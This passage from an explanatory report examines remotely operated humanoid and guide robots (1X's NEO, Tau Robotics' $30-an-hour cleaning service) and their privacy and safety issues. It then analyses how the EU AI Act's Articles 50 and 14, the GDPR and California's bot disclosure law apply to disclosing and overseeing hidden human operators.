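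Buyers were to see the full terms of sale only when 1X invited them to complete the purchase, and they could still get their $200 deposit back for 14 days after that invitation. Børnich had been more explicit than the documents, telling the Journal that the first buyers had to accept that an employee would see them and their homes through the cameras, because 1X could not improve the product without their data.

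### Cleaners for $30 an hour

People in San Francisco can hire a humanoid robot to clean their homes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes a company there that was counting on humanoids to cope with cluttered homes. Tau Robotics, which has published unusually detailed terms for such a service, began sending robots to homes in July 2026 for $30 an hour. In December, the service was still open only to selected applicants, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026).

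Accounts differ on how much the operator does. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in if a robot gets stuck. PYMNTS describes an operator who drives the robot throughout, while AI helps with balance and motor control. The second account is probably closer to the truth, because Tau's co-founder Alex Koch told CBS that it was mostly humans who directed where the robot vacuumed, and the company's terms include the sentence "A person is controlling it."

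Tau's customers therefore know much more about who is controlling the robot than the guests at Tesla's event did. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026) quotes a further disclosure that the operator can talk through the robot but cannot hear the customer, because Tau has disabled the microphones. The mall robot's operator, by contrast, heard everything and seldom spoke.

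| | NEO Expert session | Tau visit |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A 1X employee | A Tau employee |
| When the operator is in control | At times the owner books | Throughout the visit |
| Can the operator hear the room? | Not stated on the product page | No |
| Can the operator speak through the robot? | Not stated on the product page | Yes |
| Faces | The owner can have people blurred | Tau keeps faces unblurred |
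| Private rooms | The owner can set no-go zones | Bedrooms and bathrooms are excluded unless the customer includes them |

Turning off the microphones keeps conversations private, but the operator then can't hear someone shout "Stop!". The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that anyone present can end a visit. To do so quickly, they would need a gesture the operator is sure to notice, a button, or a member of staff nearby. Ending the visit also loses the customer the $30 unless Tau chooses to refund it, which gives them a reason not to end it even when safety is at stake.

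A rival San Francisco service, Gatsby, charges $150 a visit and says it uses no live operator. But Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* notes that Gatsby had not fully explained what a remote operator could see or what it stored. A customer who chose the more expensive service for privacy would want to know when a remote operator can step in, if one can.

### What changes when the operator has hands

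When a station guide gave wrong directions, the operator could correct them if the passenger was still there, but an operator who knocks a pan off a stove can't undo the mistake. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS that humanoids can fall, and may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up. They can also pinch a person who tries to lift them. Goldberg would not want one near a child.

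Robovie was heavier than NEO, but it had wheels and could simply stop, while a robot on two legs has to keep balancing. 1X has tried to reduce the danger with a light, soft body and covered joints. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* cites Børnich as saying that NEO can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. This limit helps protect against careless operators as well as software errors, provided that it still applies during an Expert session.

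Surveillance by a humanoid's operator also goes beyond what the mall operator heard shoppers choose to tell a robot in a public place, because the operator sees the medicine by the sink and the child doing homework even when nobody speaks to the robot. Goldberg's example is receipts and bills. Tau's robots have cameras on both wrists as well as the head, so they can film the inside of a cupboard while cleaning it.

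Continuous control also takes more of the operator's time than speech does. The mall operator could click on a word and leave the robot to finish its answer, but someone steering a hand around a wine glass can't turn to another robot. Tau uses one operator per robot and, according to Maxam, usually sends two robots to a visit. Koch hopes to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning took an hour and used two robots, they would need 2,000 operator hours a week, or 50 people working 40 hours each with no gaps between cleanings.

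A booked session is not much use in an emergency. The station robot could call its operator at any time, but 1X describes Experts as people whom owners schedule. If a NEO working alone drops a bottle of oil at noon and the Expert is due at four, the robot may have no operator to help it until then. An older person who falls cannot count on an Expert being there either. Even during a session, a no-go zone around the bathroom would stop the operator from seeing someone who had fallen there.

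Some home robots use operators more like the station did. New Atlas describes Isaac 0, a laundry-folding robot from Weave Robotics, whose remote operator can step in to finish a fold neatly. The robot sits on a fixed base, so it can't fall on anyone. Token Runner cites the chief executive of Zeroth, another robot maker, who argues that remote operation in the home will be necessary for safety. That may be right, but an operator would have to be available when something goes wrong.

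### Paying for the cleaning with footage

The companies argue that using operators gets the customer's kitchen cleaned now and helps the software learn to clean kitchens later. Robots have very little experience to learn from. Goldberg, quoted in KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*, says large language models are trained on 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoids contains about one year. Simulations don't fill the gap, because they model the handling of real objects poorly.

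This helps to explain Tau's price. If the $30 covers both robots, Tau takes in $15 for each operator's hour, which is less than San Francisco's minimum wage, before paying for transport or for the robots, which cost $50,000 each to make. Tau says recording is the reason for the price. Faces go into the training data unblurred, and the company keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for it to be deleted. Even then, Tau can't remove what a model has already learned.

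Tau also says that working in real homes is the only way it knows to reach autonomy. Results from Figure, another humanoid maker, suggest that part of the learning can happen elsewhere. Figure trained a model on video of people before training it on specific tasks. According to Token Runner, this raised the success rate from 9% to 56% in 30 homes the robot had never seen. Both versions used the same task-specific data, so the video supplemented that data rather than replacing it. Still, the result weakens the case for keeping every customer's footage forever.

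Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid*, argues that 1X should sell remote work openly. In Crowe's plan, workers miles away would clean homes and hotels through robots, and 1X would earn money long before the software was ready. Crowe's conditions include clear notice when a person is in control. Kyle Vogt, who runs a home-robot company, points out that people accepted privacy trade-offs to use Uber and Airbnb. The comparison with Uber is weaker than it looks, because home robots can film inside bedrooms and the footage can be kept for training.

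Being open about remote operators is fairer to the customer, but it doesn't remove the privacy risk. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a warning about subpoenas, search warrants and intruders, any of which could expose the recordings. Børnich concedes that a security breach is always possible, according to The Jerusalem Post. Tau builds its service on hardware from the Chinese company Unitree, and in the week it launched, US regulators barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids over unpatched security flaws. Koch responds to such concerns by saying that Tau designs its own cameras, networking and computers. That should help protect the video, but someone might still be able to interfere with the robot's body.

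Critics also worry about the operators. Ynet News' *NEO* raises questions about their wages and about asking people to train the machines that may replace them. The criticism that offshoring keeps pay low fits Presto better than these two services so far, because 1X's operators work at its California headquarters and Tau's work in San Francisco. The worry about replacement is harder to dismiss, because Koch expects to phase out Tau's technicians around 2028 or 2029. The work can also be dull. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, who trains humanoids by remote control and can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

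The complaint about marketing is easier to check. Token Runner looked at ten videos from six robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, and one was partly labelled. Five did not indicate whether the robot was autonomous, and Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X. Viewers can't tell whether the robot in an unlabelled video is remote-controlled. 1X had been clearer in its launch film. Børnich explained that every action with an on-screen AI caption was fully autonomous, and those captions appeared in two scenes, answering the door and putting away dishes.

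### Who supervises the operator

Tau's operators are employees who have passed background checks. They work in the company's own building, where the live video is available only at an operator station. Tau logs every movement command along with the video. If the log also records what the software did, an investigator could establish whether a person or the software broke a vase. The company excludes some work, such as anything involving ladders, medication or cash.

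Most of this supervision happens before or after the visit. Supervisors and support staff can see footage if there is a complaint or a problem, but someone has to notice the problem first. A customer who marks a room as off-limits also relies on the operator to obey. KTVU quotes Tau as saying that operators are told about excluded areas beforehand and don't take the robot into them. A software barrier would be safer, because it would work even if the operator forgot.

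The privacy measures can make operators harder to supervise. The robot records no sound, so unless Tau records the operator's microphone separately, nobody could later check what she said to a child through the speaker. Deleting the video might also destroy evidence of misconduct. Tau keeps a written record of each job for seven years, including anything that went wrong, but this is a weaker check if the operator helps to write it. It would be better for Tau to keep the video and command log for a short period, use them only for complaints, and leave them out of the training data unless the customer agreed.

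Outside supervision of humanoid robots is only beginning. California had no comprehensive rules for commercial humanoids when San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, voted in 2026 to draft a permit scheme. A local labour representative asked who would be accountable when something went wrong. Officials would learn from the permits where companies use the robots, but the scheme's author said it was not meant to set limits on the technology.

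### When the connection drops

A humanoid that loses the connection to its operator while carrying a pan still has to stay upright and do something with the pan. Tau's technicians can put a robot into a safety mode that makes it lie down, but their command can't reach a robot that is offline, so the robot would have to detect the lost connection and respond by itself.

If the connection dropped, it would be safer for the robot to stop the task, keep balancing, move away from people if the way was clear, and then sit or lie down than to cut its power, which would make a standing humanoid fall. When the connection returned, the robot should not resume until the operator had looked around, because someone might have moved closer. Tau's software already helps with balance, and NEO makes basic decisions on its own computer, so both robots could probably do some of this.

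1X lists Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G on its product page but doesn't describe what NEO does if it loses contact with its operator. A second network makes a complete loss less likely, but even a half-second delay in the picture the operator sees can cause an accident. Before letting one of these robots work near a child, a household could reasonably ask the company to cut the connection while the robot is carrying a full glass of water.

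## The EU AI Act: telling people about the machine and keeping a human in charge

A company that sells a talking robot in the European Union has to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The article does not require the company to mention an operator. Article 14 of the same Act covers human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Neither article mentions a robot that passes a conversation back and forth between software and a person. (The Act also uses "operator" for companies that make or use AI. Here it still means the person behind the robot.)

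### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the Article 50 duty to tell people about AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the dates for Article 50, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give those for high-risk systems.

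| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with an AI system (Article 50(1)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or altered sound, pictures and text (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people about emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Design high-risk systems for human oversight (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, 2 August 2028 for products under EU safety law |

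All the duties in Article 50 therefore apply now. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

Article 50(1), which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces in full, puts the duty to inform people on the provider. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A mall that rents a robot is normally a "deployer" and has no duty under that paragraph, even if it employs the operator. The provider may therefore be responsible for the notice without knowing that an operator is listening.

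### Who is answering

Suppose the library robot that sent a man to the lost-property desk were in a European city. Software asked him to repeat his question, so the provider would have to make sure he knew he was dealing with AI. The Act makes an exception if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Visible motors and a robotic voice help make it obvious, but the European Commission limits the exception to cases with almost no doubt. The Commission also rules out the exception where the public includes people, such as children, to whom this may be less obvious. Using an operator further weakens the case for the exception, because the man can see that the robot is a machine but not whether software or a person is answering him.

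When the operator then clicked on "lost property", the answer needed no AI notice, because she had understood the question and chosen the reply, and somebody had written the words in advance. When a service mixes AI and human replies, the Commission asks it to disclose the AI ones. It exempts those that a person, as the main party to the conversation, has "properly reviewed and sent". But a robot is not exempt merely because a person may step in, so one that works alone for part of the day needs the notice however good its operator is.

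Some arrangements fall between these cases. The operator in the Japanese mall often supplied only the word a visitor had said. If a language model then wrote the reply, nobody would have reviewed it, and the notice would be necessary. The same applies to the Expo operator's buttons, which prompted a second robot to speak. An operator who approves every AI reply is reviewing them, but it is doubtful that she is the main party to a conversation the visitor thinks he is having with a robot, so a cautious provider would give the notice.

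When the operator speaks through the robot, it relays her speech like a telephone, and Article 50(1) requires nothing for her words. Software that converts her voice may still fall under the marking rule, though a mark that only a machine can read would not help the man in the library. The Commission expects a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice, but not on assistive voices for disabled people. A voice converted to sound like a robot's fits neither example well. For live sound that nobody records, the provider may leave out the mark if adding it isn't feasible and listeners know that AI has generated or altered what they hear.

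The software that calls the operator can create a separate duty. In Kawahara's pilot, a trained model judged whether a speaker had lost interest. If a European robot inferred boredom from someone's face or voice, it could well count as an emotion recognition system, and whoever used it would have to tell people it was in use. The Act also bans most emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. The later Kyoto rules, which used seconds of silence and the length of a reply, would probably avoid both the duty and the ban.

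The Act does not cover systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research, though research ethics and data protection law still apply. A university could play people AI and human voices without saying which is which, to test whether they can tell the difference. But a robot that also served a mall's customers would need the notice.

### When "you are talking to an AI" misleads

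The European Commission suggests wording such as "You are interacting with an AI system", and wants people to know that the other party is not human. With an operator on call, the other party can change from machine to human or back within a minute.

| What is happening | Is an AI notice necessary? | Is "You are talking to an AI" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Software answers and nobody is listening | Yes | Yes |
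| Software answers while the operator listens | Yes | Yes, but it suggests that nobody can hear |
| The operator picks a canned answer | Not for that answer | No, a person understood the question and chose the reply |
| The operator speaks through the robot | Not for those words | No |

The second row is the most worrying, because the notice is true and the provider has met its duty. A man who reads it may mention an illness while asking the way to a clinic, believing that only software will hear him. Without the notice, he might have wondered whether a person was listening. So a rule meant to stop people from mistaking software for a person can make them more likely to believe, wrongly, that no person is involved.

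Under the Commission's guidelines, a notice should avoid deceiving people before and throughout the interaction. The Commission recommends spoken reminders where appropriate if the AI's role changes, and the provider must design the system to disclose that it is AI when someone asks. But these rules concern people who mistake AI for a human. At Tesla's party, a robot said it couldn't disclose how much of it was AI. Software that gave this answer in Europe would break the Commission's rule on answering such questions, but Article 50(1) has no matching rule for an operator who speaks through the robot.

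A better notice would be "This robot uses AI. A member of staff may also be listening or answering." The first sentence meets the legal duty, and the second corrects the false impression. They should stay separate, because "AI or staff may assist you" would be too vague.

The notice has to be where people will see or hear it, and the Commission does not accept one that appears only in the terms and conditions. The Commission also counts each person's first encounter with the system separately, so a babysitter who meets a household robot must be told that it uses AI, even if the owner already knows. Article 50 does not give her the same right to be told about a remote operator.

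### What data protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, comes closer to covering the operator. A voice or picture that can identify someone is personal data, and sending it to an operator's headset generally counts as processing even if nobody records it. The organisation responsible needs a legal basis for this and may not collect more than its purpose requires. When it collects the data, it must tell people who it is, why it wants the data, how long it will keep them and who else will receive them. A drive-through that sent diners' orders to another company's agents outside Europe would have to tell diners that too.

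It is less clear whether the organisation must say that a person is listening. In a 2023 case involving a Finnish bank, Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that employees who handle data on their employer's instructions are not "recipients". A sign could therefore explain that the library uses visitors' voices to answer their questions, list no recipients, and leave the man thinking that only software hears him. But the GDPR also requires organisations to treat people's data fairly and transparently, and a regulator could reasonably decide that hiding a live listener breaks that rule.

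The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. This may exempt a homeowner who puts on a headset and looks around the living room through the robot, but not a company employee who does the same during a booked chore.

An AI notice does not replace any of this information, because Article 50 leaves other transparency duties in place. The GDPR may change, since proposed amendments to it were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

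### California and the opposite deception

California's 2018 bot disclosure law, SB 1001, prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them and influence a purchase or a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated online account for which "all or substantially all" of the actions are not the result of a person.

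A guide robot in a shopping centre falls outside the definition because it is not an online account. Even if it were, an operator who supplied two or three words in every conversation might be enough to exclude it. Article 50 is broader, since it covers physical robots and doesn't depend on an intention to deceive. But neither law covers a company that lets a person's work pass as a machine's.

### Should the law require disclosure of the operator?

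Existing law may be enough. The GDPR requires fairness towards anyone whose voice reaches the operator, and EU consumer law prohibits traders from misleading customers about the main characteristics of a product or service. The European Commission accepts that AI can be such a characteristic. By the same reasoning, a company would mislead customers if it sold a robot as autonomous while its employees controlled it remotely to do chores. A new duty to disclose human involvement would also be hard to define. It might cover a supervisor who listens to one conversation in a hundred, or an engineer who reads transcripts a week later. People also stop reading notices when they see too many, a problem the Commission calls "banner blindness".

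However, consumer law protects people in their dealings with traders, so it does little for a pupil who tells a classroom robot about a quarrel. Under the GDPR, a privacy notice can be complete on paper without mentioning the human listener. The American order against Presto protected the company's investors rather than diners. Article 50 has also made it more misleading not to mention the operator, because people now read an official-looking notice that they are dealing with AI.

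This last point seems decisive. A narrow duty would be enough. If a person can hear, see or answer through a robot in real time, the AI notice must include that fact. The words "in real time" exclude the engineer with the transcripts, and the provider would only have to add one sentence to a sign it needs anyway. The Commission could do part of this without new legislation. It plans to review its guidelines in light of experience, and could add an AI notice that omits a robot's hidden listener as an example of a misleading notice.

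### Article 14 as a yardstick

Telling people about an operator doesn't make her an effective supervisor. Article 14 sets out what effective supervision requires for high-risk systems. Most guide robots are unlikely to be high-risk, so this section uses the article only as a standard for comparison.

A system is high-risk if its use is listed in the Act. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. Giving directions is not a listed use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, clarifies that software intended only to assist users does not have a safety function. A robot that graded pupils or read people's emotions could still be high-risk.

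A household humanoid could hurt someone, but it may fall outside Article 14 for another reason. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moved EU machinery law to a different section of the Act's list of product laws. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, only a few articles of the Act apply to products in that section, and Article 14 is not among them. Safety rules for the AI in such a machine would then have to come mainly from machinery law.

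The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The person in charge must be able to do what the first column below describes, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The other columns apply these requirements to the station operator, who did not follow a conversation until the robot called, and the Kyoto operator, who could act only when prompted.

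| What the person must be able to do | Station operator | Kyoto operator |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and watch for faults | Had two hours of training, but heard only conversations the software had flagged | Heard and watched the whole conversation |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system | Had to assume that all was well unless the sphere turned red | Could compare each reply with what the user had said |
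| Interpret its output correctly | Had to work out what was wrong after joining | Had a transcript and the reason for each prompt |
| Override it or decide not to use it | Only after a call | Only after a prompt |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Controlled the robot from the call until the visitor had finished | Could speak in its place, but only after a prompt |

The station operator does badly on the first requirement, which weakens the others. The robot usually called him when visitors fell silent or repeated themselves, but not when a passenger believed the wrong directions and walked away. He saw only the failures the software had detected, so even after months in the job he would have had a poor idea of how often it was confidently wrong. Overreliance usually means accepting a system's answers too readily, but he relied too much on its alarms, assuming the robot had made no error if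 it didn't call him.

Article 14 requires that an operator be able to override the system "in any particular situation". The Kyoto operator could hear a mistake as it happened, but a rule of the experiment stopped her from stepping in, even though she had a microphone button on her screen. Changing her instructions would have fixed this. But operators in the team's earlier pilot could step in whenever they liked and nearly half never did, so they didn't provide much oversight even with the power that Article 14 describes.

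Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission platform, argues that having a person approve an AI system's output does not in itself show effective oversight. In its example, a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, and the test is whether the organisation could show six months later what the clinician saw. A robot's owner could keep a log of the speech the software recognised, its replies, and when the operator was listening or in control. Also keeping recordings of visitors' voices would make the log more useful, but would be hard to reconcile with the duty to collect no more data than necessary.

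An operator who speaks through the robot is doing the software's job, not overseeing it. Even if she does that job well, she may not know what the robot tells people when it works alone. A fallback operator should count as overseeing the robot only if she can follow what the software is doing in time to correct it and can act on her own judgement. Neither the station operator nor the Kyoto operator meets both conditions. The mall operator comes closest, because she heard every conversation and could change the robot's next behaviour, but she was told to intervene as little as possible.

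But the station operator's ignorance also gave people more privacy, because he overheard less. As a compromise, an operator could listen to a random sample of the conversations that the software has not flagged, with a notice that staff may do so. The station operator was in control for only a quarter of the experiment, so he would have had time for this. He would still have missed most of the robot's wrong directions, but he could have learned how common they were and which places the robot confused.
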